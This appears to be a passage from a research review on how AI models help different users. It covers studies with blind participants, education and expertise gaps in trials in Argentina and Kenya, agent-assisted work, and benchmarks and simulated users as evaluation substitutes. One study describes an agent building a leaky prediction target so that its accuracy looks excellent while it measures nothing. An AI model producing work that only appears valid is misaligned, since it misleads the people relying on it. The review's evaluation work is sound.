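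With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also said that touching a chart helped them work out what to ask the chatbot later, a benefit that may be larger over months of use than in one session.

### Planting known errors

Researchers can measure undetected errors directly by giving people answers that the researchers know to be wrong. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) came close to this with an older object recogniser. Twelve blind or low-vision people used it at home, twice on each of 15 packaged products, and judged whether each label it gave was right. They caught only 49 per cent of the errors on average, although they were looking for them, and did no better the second time. They rejected about 4 per cent of the correct labels.

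The recogniser made those errors by itself, so participants faced different numbers and kinds of mistake. Other tools err too rarely for this approach. *NaviNote* (2026), a study of a navigation assistant, reports one case in 605 of a participant accepting fabricated information. Planting the errors gives everyone the same test:

1. Collect errors that the assistant really makes, such as a wrong date or amount, and put them into a fixed share of otherwise correct answers. Use sample letters and packages, never someone's own medicine.
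2. Ask for consent to a study in which some answers may be deliberately wrong, without saying which ones.
3. Let participants check however they normally would, and record what they decide, how sure they are and how long it takes.
4. Count both the errors they catch and the correct answers they reject.
5. Afterwards, go through every planted error in a format the participant can use, and let them withdraw their data.

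The warning in step 2 makes people more alert, so they will probably catch more errors than they would in daily life. Hiding the purpose would be more realistic, but it would mean deceiving people about a tool they depend on, and an ethics committee should require a strong reason. Spreading a few planted errors over two weeks of ordinary sample tasks may reduce the extra alertness without deception.

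Participants can keep believing a false description after being told it is wrong. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) reports that wrong output from a computer vision system harmed blind users' understanding in ways that even human help could not fully correct. During debriefing, researchers should therefore ask participants to state the correct fact.

Step 4 matters because someone who doubts everything catches every error but gets little use from the assistant. Suppose one person catches 8 of 10 planted errors but rejects 12 of 30 correct answers, while another catches 6 errors and rejects only 1 correct answer. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the second person does better, with 5 mistakes against 14. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the first person does better, with a weighted total of 32 against 41.

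### Cognitive, hearing, speech and motor disabilities

All of these studies recruited people because of their eyesight, so the figures do not show how much people with other disabilities benefit. Researchers can still use the same steps to identify possibilities to test with those groups, keeping in mind that many people have more than one disability.

| Disability | Where benefit might be lost | What to record |
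|---|---|---|
| Intellectual disability or memory problems | Remembering a long answer or choosing among its suggestions | Whether the person can carry out the next step |
| Dyslexia | Reading a dense reply | Understanding of the same reply in print and read aloud |
| Deafness | Using a voice assistant, or reading in a second language after a sign language | Success with speech, text and signing |
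| Speech disability | Getting a voice assistant to recognise the request | The share of requests it recognises |
| Motor disability | Typing all the facts, or replying before a time limit | Facts left out, effort and abandoned attempts |

Simplified text also needs testing with the readers it is meant for. *SimplifyMyText* (2025) distinguishes plain language, for the general public, from easy language, a simpler form for people with cognitive or reading disabilities. A trial of plain language can't establish that easy language works. In the large trial by Guidroz and colleagues, scores fell by up to about 9 percentage points when readers could not look back at the text. A comprehension test for people with memory problems should therefore keep the text in view, unless they would have to remember it in real life.

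### Trials with few, very different people

Trials that compare separate groups may need thousands of participants, which is rarely possible for an uncommon disability. Researchers can instead have each person work both with the assistant and with their usual method, so that lasting differences between people cancel out. They should vary which comes first, because people improve with practice and tire during long sessions. This design suits tasks that people can repeat with new material, such as reading letters. It is less suitable for studying learning, because people keep what they learned in the first condition. Such studies therefore need different material in each condition, such as the two chart types that He and colleagues used.

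A single-case trial repeats the comparison many times with one person. Suppose four people each read 12 official letters, in six pairs of similar difficulty. For each pair, a coin toss decides which letter each person reads with an assistant and which with their usual method. Graders count how many of ten important facts the person can state afterwards.

| Participant | Usual method | Assistant | Difference | Pairs in which the assistant did better |
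|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, uses a screen reader | 5 | 8 | +3 | 6 of 6 |
| Blind and hard of hearing, reads braille | 6 | 7 | +1 | 4 of 6 |
| Low vision, uses a magnifier | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| Blind, with memory problems | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0 of 6 |

The average difference is +0.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2.8 to +3.8, which is too wide to show whether the assistant helped or harmed the group on average. The individual results are more informative. If the assistant made no difference to the first participant, all six pairs would favour the same condition only 2 times in 64, or about 3 per cent of the time. The same is true for the fourth participant, who did worse with the assistant every time. Repeating the trial with new letters would show whether these results recur.

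Partial pooling combines each person's result with the group's:

pooled estimate = group average + w × (person's difference − group average)

Here w is the share of the variance in results that comes from true differences between people rather than from noise in each person's result. If each person's differences between paired letters have a standard deviation of 1.5, the noise variance is 1.5² ÷ 6 = 0.375. The four results have a variance of 4.33, which leaves about 3.96 for true differences, so w is 3.96 ÷ 4.33 = 0.91. The first participant's estimate moves from 3 to 2.8 and the fourth's from −2 to −1.8. With noisier results, w would be smaller and the estimates would move further towards the average. Four people are too few to estimate w well, so researchers should show the individual results too.

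Averaging results across disabilities can hide what matters most, as its critics say. In the product study by Padma Reddy and colleagues, the average score for the desk organiser was 11 per cent because one former carpenter got 75 per cent of the steps right and the other six people got none. But a developer can't design separately for every individual. Grouping people by how they reach and check an answer is probably more useful than grouping them by diagnosis. For example, a person with a tremor and a blind person may need the same fix if they both dictate their requests.

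### Making the study accessible

If a study is inaccessible, its results reflect its own barriers as well as the assistant's. Padma Reddy and colleagues read the consent form aloud and let participants use their own phones, screen readers and preferred AI apps. Letting people use their own tools makes results more realistic but harder to attribute to one tool, so researchers should log which tool each person used. People with intellectual disabilities may need an easy-language consent form and a supporter of their choice. Researchers can check consent by asking participants to explain the study in their own words.

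For their study website, He and colleagues had the screen reader announce each new reply and marked every message as a heading so that people could jump between messages. A blind co-author helped test the site. One recruit still couldn't take part because of technical trouble with the video call, so the researchers found a replacement. Researchers should report such cases, because leaving them out makes technology look easier to use than it is.

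Recruitment can have the same effect. Everyone in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues was already an expert user of apps that describe images, and the one by He and colleagues was open only to people who could read braille and were working or studying. Rehabilitation classes would be a better place to find people who have recently lost their sight.

Disabled co-researchers can find faults before a trial begins. None of the *CORAL* researchers is blind, so they paid two blind consultants $40 an hour to comment on the study design and test the software. Liu and colleagues developed TouchingSpace over 14 months with a blind co-designer. In the first pilot, the trackpad worked like a mouse, and the co-designer couldn't tell where on the map their finger was, so the team gave every place a fixed position. The co-designer had also lost some hearing and warned against assuming that all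 blind people have the same remaining senses, so the map marks each place with vibration as well as sound and speech.

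## Interpreting who gains, by expertise and education

In the first large workplace trials, AI assistants helped less skilled workers most. One might have expected less skilled and less educated people to benefit least, because people who can't check an answer may gain little from an assistant. In the customer-support study, the assistant raised the productivity of novice and lower-skilled agents by 30 to 34 per cent and barely changed that of the most experienced. Among 444 professionals doing writing tasks, ChatGPT helped the weaker writers most. Among 758 management consultants, those who started out weaker improved by about 43 per cent with AI, compared with 17 per cent for the top half. All three studies used models from 2023 or earlier.

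These studies compared people in the same occupation, whom employers had already selected for it. They leave open what AI does to the gap between people with very different schooling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to measure that gap, which they report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

### The Argentine experiment

Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025. The low-education group (520 people) had finished high school but had completed less than half of any further course. The high-education group (654 people) had completed more than half of one. The researchers randomly chose 562 participants to receive an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1.

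Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They studied a report containing text, a figure and a table, then wrote a reply that had to identify the cause and propose a solution. A language model graded the replies. Two students also graded a tenth of them by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their marks correlated above 0.9 with the model's. After replying, everyone answered three questions about the same problem without using AI.

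| | Low education | High education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Follow-up score, never had AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up score, after having AI | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

The scores are in standard deviations, with zero set at the average of the low-education group without AI. AI raised scores on the main task by 1.242 for the low-education group and 0.834 for the high-education group, a statistically significant difference of 0.408. This closed about three quarters of the gap between the groups. The remaining gap of 0.139 was not significant, but the trial was too small to show that it had disappeared. Low-education participants with AI did much better than high-education participants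 without it.

The choice of scale affects how much AI appears to narrow the gap between education groups. AI raised the share of people who found the cause by 34.6 percentage points in the low-education group and 23.4 in the high-education group. But it prevented similar shares of the failures that would otherwise have occurred, 69 and 66 per cent respectively.

Differences in AI use do not explain why low-education participants benefited more. Some people ignored the assistant, and an estimated 13 per cent of the control group used AI against the rules. But AI use was higher among those offered the assistant than in the control group by almost the same amount at both education levels, 70 percentage points in the low-education group and 71 in the high-education group. Dividing each group's benefit by its difference in use gives an effect of using AI of about 1.8 standard deviations for low-education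 participants and 1.2 for high-education participants.

The conversation logs contain clues to why the gap narrowed. Users in both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the task's parts. About two thirds asked the assistant to draft the reply. The researchers had loaded the boss's report into the assistant beforehand, so users could not get a worse answer by leaving out a decisive fact. High-education users gave more detailed instructions and more often organised the conversation into steps. Low-education users were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text in full. Pasting often worked here, and 64 per cent of all users' replies included a full copy.

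Having AI during the task slightly improved the low-education group's scores on the follow-up questions (0.171) and had no significant effect on the high-education group's (0.071). These two effects do not differ significantly. The questions came straight after the task and covered the same problem, so they test recall rather than the ability to solve a new problem alone. Among people who had asked for a lot of help, those who spent longer than the median time on the task scored 0.732 on the follow-up and the rest scored 0.065. People chose how long to spend, so part of this difference may reflect motivation.

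The researchers had piloted the tasks to ensure that low-education participants would find them challenging. The trial therefore shows how AI can change an education gap where one exists, but not how common such gaps are. It also gave everyone the same access to AI and a tutorial, whereas more educated workers already use AI more. Lichtinger warns in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such trials support conclusions about economic inequality less well than they might seem to, because they leave out several ways AI affects inequality.

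### The Kenyan trial

The best-known case of AI widening a gap is the trial of business advice in Kenya, which found harm among weaker businesses (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements. A random half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the others received business guides, which hardly anyone used. The researchers surveyed revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times over the following two months.

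The AI assistant's average effect on business performance was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had planned in advance to compare businesses above and below the median for earlier performance. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant worsened low performers' results by nearly 10 per cent, while high performers may have done over 15 per cent better. The two effects differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations.

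Otis and colleagues then looked for where the groups diverged. Low and high performers asked similar numbers and kinds of questions, got similar suggestions and were about equally likely to change something. They differed in which suggestions they carried out, out of the nearly two dozen the average owner received. Low performers tended to cut prices and advertise more, while high performers made changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

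A price cut can easily reduce a trader's profit. Suppose a trader buys shirts for 400 shillings each and sells 100 a month at 500, for a monthly profit of 10,000 shillings. Cutting the price by 10 per cent halves the profit on each shirt, so the trader must sell 200 a month to earn as much as before. An assistant can't tell whether the cut is wise without information about the trader's costs and customers.

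Random assignment makes the difference in benefit credible, but the evidence for what caused that difference is weaker. The analysis of what people implemented was exploratory, and high performers may also have had more money to spend on changes. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access", and that human coaches might supply some of that expertise.

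The low performers in Kenya were not equivalent to the low-education group in Argentina. The median owner in the Kenyan sample had a college degree, so at least half of the owners would have counted as highly educated in the Argentine trial. Both results could hold for the same person. For example, a graduate with a failing shop might write a better email with AI but also get into a price war by following its advice.

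### Students, programmers and debaters

Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students either Python or game theory in a single session. A randomly chosen two thirds of the students had GPT-4o for studying, an assignment and review, and everyone then took an exam without it. The researchers sorted the students who had AI by how they used it on the assignment. Some copied its answers or never used it, while others tried the problem first, questioned the answers or corrected mistakes.

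Students who copied did little better than the control group, while those who engaged more actively scored higher. Students from higher-ranked universities and those with more prior knowledge were generally more likely to engage actively. They also tended to gain more from AI, although this comparison was exploratory and the Python control group had only 27 people.

The paper's title overstates how much these habits explain. In game theory, accounting for how students used AI reduced the exam advantage linked to university rank by 14 per cent and the advantage linked to prior knowledge by 19 per cent. In Python, the reductions were about 31 per cent, so most of the advantage remained in both subjects. All the students compared had AI, and better-prepared students would probably have scored higher without it too.

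Results can differ even within one occupation. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers in which less experienced developers gained more, and an analysis of data from over 160,000 developers in which experienced ones gained most. In sales, inexperienced e-commerce agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones, according to research cited by Dang and Nguyen (2026) in *Verified, not generated*. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists telemarketing and a university debating competition among the cases where high performers gained more. Of the ten studies that Benzell and Myers (2025) list in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, AI narrowed gaps in seven and widened them in three. The count is a weak guide to what a new trial would find, since it depends on which tasks researchers chose.

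### Explanations for the opposite results

The Argentine and Kenyan trials differed in how much work remained after the assistant had answered. An Argentine participant could paste the draft and send it, while a Kenyan business owner had to pick from many suggestions, adapt one to the business and carry it out. Weaker performers catch up when the answer is nearly the finished product, because it is easy to use, but differences in judgement affect the result when the answer is a list of options.

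This explanation fits both trials, but the trials also differed in model, country, outcome and duration. A better test would change only the form of the help. For example, researchers could randomly give drivers either a finished appeal letter or five possible arguments, then compare the benefit to drivers who know parking law with the benefit to those who don't. If the explanation is right, the finished letter should help drivers who don't know parking law relatively more.

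Users also differ in whether they can spot errors. When consultants used AI on a task beyond the model's ability, they were less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise needed to tell good output from bad. They argue that AI widens gaps when users carry this burden and narrows them when someone else does.

One study looked at a first-year economics course at a UK university. For one half of the course, students received AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides, which were based on the course documents and checked by a named tutor. Marks on that half rose by an average of 2.34 out of 50 compared with the other half and with the previous year's students. About three quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. This is what the study's theory predicts, but no group received unchecked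 AI materials, so extra material of any kind might have had the same effect. Students may also have moved revision time from the other half of the course.

An assistant may persuade people with little expertise more easily. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, people with less investment expertise felt more influenced by the AI. They also shifted their choices further towards its advice, but this difference was not significant. Greater influence would help or hurt them depending on whether the advice was good.

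Feedback might let people without much expertise learn when to distrust an assistant. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 older studies, comparing people who had AI with the better of the person alone or the AI alone. When the AI explained its advice and people learned the right answer after each case, the combination tended to do better, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse by 0.31. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally. The Kenyan owners could not easily learn this way, because a price cut takes weeks to show results and sales change for many other reasons.

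Weaker performers also have more room to improve. If everyone submitted the assistant's answer, everyone would get the same score, and those who started lowest would gain most. A ceiling effect would exaggerate this difference in gains. In the Argentine trial, 21 per cent of the high-education group with AI scored between 9.75 and 10 out of 10, against 13 per cent of the low-education group, so the remaining gap might have been somewhat larger on harder tasks. But most participants scored well below the maximum, so a ceiling can't explain the whole result.

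Guidance that helps beginners can become useless or harmful for people who already know the subject, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Experts have to read the guidance and reconcile it with a method they already have, which takes time and attention. For example, a solicitor who wants only the deadline for an appeal might have to read an explanation of what an appeal is.

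The slowdown among METR's experienced programmers and the occasional drop in quality among the best customer-support agents are consistent with this effect. Neither study varied how much guidance people got, so the cause may have been something else, such as bad suggestions. To test for the effect, researchers could randomly give beginners and experts either a full explanation or a short answer with the same facts. If the effect occurs, beginners should do better with the full explanation and experts with the short answer.

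### A model of skills and automation

Benzell and Myers show how the same technology can narrow a gap and later widen it. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker's output in the simplest version is

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2).

A technology can do task 1 at level A. Workers use it only if A is higher than their own skill at it, so output becomes √(max(skill at task 1, A) × skill at task 2). Suppose a job consists of analysing data (task 1) and explaining the results to clients (task 2), and the AI can only analyse data. The stronger worker has a skill of 9 at both tasks, and the weaker has 4 at both.

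| AI's level at analysis | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

At first only the weaker worker has a reason to use the AI, so the gap shrinks. Once the AI is better than both workers at analysis, both use it, and the gap in units of output widens again because the stronger worker's better explanations let them get more from each improvement. But the ratio of the stronger worker's output to the weaker one's falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and then stays there, however good the AI becomes.

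The result also depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Suppose one worker has a skill level of 16 at analysis and 4 at explaining, and another has 4 and 9. Their outputs are 8 and 6. An AI that explains at level 9 raises the first worker's output to 12 and leaves the second's at 6, so the gap grows from the start. An AI that analyses at level 16 raises the second worker's output to 12 and leaves the first's at 8, which reverses their order.

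Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between mathematical and verbal test scores among 1,618 US workers. They suggest that most trials so far have narrowed gaps between workers because people who are good at one cognitive skill tend to be good at others, and the technology was better than the weakest workers but not the best. If so, the early trials are a poor guide to the effects of much stronger models. Hiring complicates the prediction, because workers a firm hires at similar overall skill levels may have opposite strengths.

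The model assumes that workers know how good the technology is and use it only when it would do better than they would. Nobody in the model can therefore be worse off for having AI, so it cannot produce the Kenyan result. Benzell and Myers acknowledge this problem and suggest that people in such trials may have had biased beliefs. The model also holds the job and the workers' skills fixed, which is reasonable for a short experiment but not for years of use.

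### A model of skill, effort and AI literacy

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a model in which people can lose output because they choose how hard to work. Output depends on the sum of the user's effort and the joint contribution of skill and AI, and each extra unit of that sum adds no more output than the one before. Users choose the effort that maximizes output minus the cost of effort. If the AI always works, they put in less effort, but output never falls as long as their skill stays the same.

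The result changes if the AI sometimes fails and users must choose how much effort to put in before they know whether it has. Suppose a report needs 10 units of input, and anything more adds nothing. Each of those units adds 1 to the user's net benefit, and each unit of effort subtracts 0.5. The user has no relevant skill. The AI works 80 per cent of the time and otherwise contributes nothing.

| AI's contribution when it works | User's effort | Average output | Output minus cost of effort |
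|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 units | 6 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| 6 units | 4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

The more capable AI lowers average output because the user does less work and has less to fall back on when the AI fails. A skilled user who can contribute 8 units without effort never falls below 8, so their average output drops only to 9.6. Even the unskilled user is better off overall, because the saved effort is worth more than the lost output. A trial that measured only report quality would show harm, even though the user would have good reason to recommend the assistant.

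Aouad and colleagues then add AI literacy, the ability to evaluate the AI's output critically. They also let skill grow with effort and fade over time. Under these conditions, a population can split into a high-skill and a low-skill group, because people with an early advantage put in more effort and pull further ahead. They show this for one production function, and the main version of their model assumes that users ignore how today's effort affects their future skill.

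The paper shows that these mechanisms could produce the patterns in the trials, but not that they did. Testing whether they did would require measuring effort and the ability to catch errors separately from skill at the task. Experiments often use education or past performance as a stand-in for all three. The Kenyan low performers may also have overestimated how often the advice was right, which this example leaves out.

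### The October 2026 meta-analysis

A single trial covers only one task, so an average across many is useful. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the results, with small checks by the researchers and a second AI model. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI.

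People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In the Oxford medical trial, people using the models also scored far below the models alone.

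Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a comparison of experts with novices. Their closest result is that people gained more in experiments where the AI alone outperformed the people alone. This suggests that novices, whom the AI more often outperforms, should usually gain more. For example, if the AI alone scores 70, a novice alone 40 and an expert alone 80, the novice might reach 60 with AI and the expert 83. The novice gains 20 points and the expert 3, but only the expert outscores the AI alone.

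That inference uses differences between experiments to draw conclusions about differences between people, and it can be wrong. Experiments with stronger AI also tended to involve decisions rather than creative work, and the researchers analysed each feature separately. Paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which might be due to low motivation, easy tasks or something else.

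The average benefit of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the average doesn't show whether AI narrowed gaps between users, widened them or left them unchanged. Because only peer-reviewed experiments were included, many used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

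### When the assistant does the work

Many assistants now act as agents that carry out multi-step tasks instead of only giving advice. This could remove some of the differences found in the earlier trials. Writing a detailed request matters less if the agent can find the missing information, and people who struggle to act on advice gain more if the agent does the work for them. Judging whether the result is sound may then matter more, because users see less of how the agent reached it.

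In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute.

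When given a single request, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same columns it then used for prediction. For example, it could label everyone who works long hours as likely to leave and then "predict" leaving from working hours. The accuracy looks excellent but doesn't measure how well the model predicts who will actually leave. Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw.

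Novices more often delegated the decisions to the agent, while experts broke the task into parts and examined its output. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often left part of the task unfinished to check the agent's work. A researcher who scored only how much people finished could conclude that the agent equalises performance, or even that expertise is a handicap.

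People who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied, but graders did not rate their work higher. Stated willingness to delegate was also a weak predictor of how much people delegated, so a questionnaire would be a poor substitute for recording what they did.

With 20 people and no group working without AI, the study can't measure how much anyone benefited. Experts might also have finished if given the several days that the company gave job applicants for the same task. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

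An agent's effect is harder to predict in a case like the Kenyan one. Low performers might gain most if the agent could examine a shop's accounts and choose the right change itself. But if it carried out generic advice, it could cut prices before the owner had time to doubt the idea. Researchers could randomly assign owners to an agent that acts without approval, one that acts only after the owner approves, an assistant that only advises, or their usual sources of advice. Comparing the benefit to low and high performers in each group would show whether the Kenyan gap came from carrying out the advice or from choosing it.

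## Using benchmarks, simulated users and usage logs in place of participants

A trial that compares several kinds of agent among weak and strong business owners would take months, and developers often replace their models sooner. In place of participants, they therefore use benchmarks, simulated users (language models that play a person consulting an assistant) and logs of what real users have typed.

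Replacing participants with substitutes saves more time than money. Participants in the Oxford medical trial received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and data collection took under eight weeks. A benchmark or simulation could have been run in a day, but doctors would still have had to write the scenarios and agree on the answers.

### Exam questions and real users

Bean and colleagues checked MedQA, a large benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, against their own participants' results. They used the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the relevant questions with the results of people who had used that model, which gave 30 comparisons for each outcome.

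The exam score was higher than the users' success rate in all 30 comparisons for naming a relevant condition and in 26 of 30 for choosing the right service. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded.

Exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated, so the benchmark didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. If it had, it could have been useful even though its scores were always too high. Noise may explain some of the mismatch. Only six questions covered tinnitus, for example, so a single answer moved that score by 17 points. But an exam question also supplies all the facts and a list of possible answers, so it doesn't test the steps at which most of the participants failed.

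### How the answer format changes the error rate

A benchmark's format can change its result even when the cases stay the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6 per cent of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. They told the assistant to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

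In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran six other models on the 60 original cases, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
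|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The last column rests on only four cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. The judges scored every under-triaged free-text answer to the patient-style messages as C, "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers advised more caution than that. For one ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. Because the models wrote new answers for each format, the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

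The effect of format changes direction, so no simple correction for it is available. In an asthma case that the researchers wrote themselves, three of five models recommended emergency care in 0 to 24 per cent of runs when they had to answer with a letter and in every run when they could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had earlier concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that claim after the larger test. Rankings also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 placing first of the six models with the original prompt and fifth when it answered patient-style messages in free text.

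Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the cause of these failures inside three small open models. With patient-style messages, answering in free text instead of picking a letter raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in one model and lowered it by 10 and 7 points in the others, although the 7-point drop was not significant. A simple classifier could identify emergencies from the models' internal activity on the case description about equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker at the point where the models picked a letter. So the format probably affects how a model chooses its answer more than how it reads the case.

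Three fifths of the free-text answers in the larger test depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. The researchers therefore recommend letting the assistant ask questions and giving it scripted replies before scoring its advice. This method is cheap and repeatable, but whoever writes the script decides what the patient notices and understands, so the method tests only the assistant's side of the conversation.

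### How a simulated user works

A simulated user writes its own replies. The usual set-up has five steps:

1. Write a brief with the user's goal, the facts of the case and perhaps a profile of the person. The assistant does not see it.
2. Instruct a language model to play this person, reveal information as a person would and invent nothing.
3. Have the simulated user write the first message. A program then passes messages back and forth between the two models.
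4. Stop when the simulated user has what it needs or reaches a limit on the number of messages.
5. Ask the simulated user the questions that human participants would answer, or have another model rate the conversation.

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing every patient. They instructed it to have no medical knowledge, use lay terms and keep messages short. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each of the three assistants, producing 300 conversations.

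The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations and chose the right service in 57.3 per cent, far above the human participants' results. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. Real people given the same scenario make different choices, and a trial of whether an assistant helps some users more than others has to measure that variation.

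A developer also could not have relied on the simulated patients to find the scenarios in which people needed more help. For choosing a service, the regression slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so when simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than another, people did only 6 to 10 points better on average. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.17, −0.01 and −0.01. Each slope comes from ten scenarios and has a margin of error of up to 0.51 either way, so a moderate relation is still possible.

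### Adding a profile of the user

Giving a simulated user a more detailed brief can help. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. They then had GPT-4o simulate users on the same tasks, with or without a profile of the real user. A full profile covered the person's knowledge or preferences and more than 25 habits of writing and interaction, such as message length and how often they asked for clarification.

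| | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human ratings, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Agreement with human ratings, best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Cost per conversation, simulated with profile | $0.09 | $0.10 |
| Cost per conversation, human | $5.33 | $6.50 |

Agreement here is a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, across 27 combinations of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the model that did the rating, since even on the human conversations its ratings had a correlation with people's ratings of only 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing.

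The improvement may be smaller for new users, because Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation they were trying to reproduce. The profile can also carry information about the assistant as well as the user. For example, a person may ask for clarification ten times because the assistant explained badly. The correlations in the table concern ratings, not outcomes.

Adding detail to a simulated user's profile did not always help. For tutoring, a profile of interaction habits alone worked best, and the simulator followed each habit less reliably as the profile grew. Simulated users also struggled to make grammatical mistakes. A simulator also has to reproduce the variation between real people. In 35 per cent of 34 pairs of people who had worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one person got the right answer.

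### Simulators trained on real users' messages

Most simulated users run on models trained to be good assistants, which affects how they write. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated users with the real users in 1,000 conversations. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-5.2 playing a user with a relevant background wrote 2,102. Simulated users also generally disclosed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback, which makes an assistant's job easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested 31 simulators against 451 people and found that agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more faithfully.

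The alternative is to train a model to write what users wrote. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. A model trained only to imitate users sounds natural but drifts off task, so they trained it further with two rewards. One was for conveying the task it was given, and the other was for writing messages that a second model, trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones, classified as real. They retrained the second model every 25 steps so that the simulator could not keep earning the reward with a single trick.

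The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced a valid conversation for 46.2 per cent of tasks, against 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to end properly, avoid basic faults such as copying the brief, convey at least 80 per cent of the required information and pass as human on at least one of three detectors. Only 10.2 per cent of conversations by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model instructed to act as a user, passed the detectors. A simulator that sounds like a user may still not succeed and fail where real users do.

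*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested that link for conversational search systems. A model with suitable instructions ranked 12 systems much as expert assessors did, even without a description of the user. But when the same kind of model wrote the searches, its results overstated how well the systems served people whose own searches found little. It found a relevant passage on 57 per cent of the turns where real users had found none.

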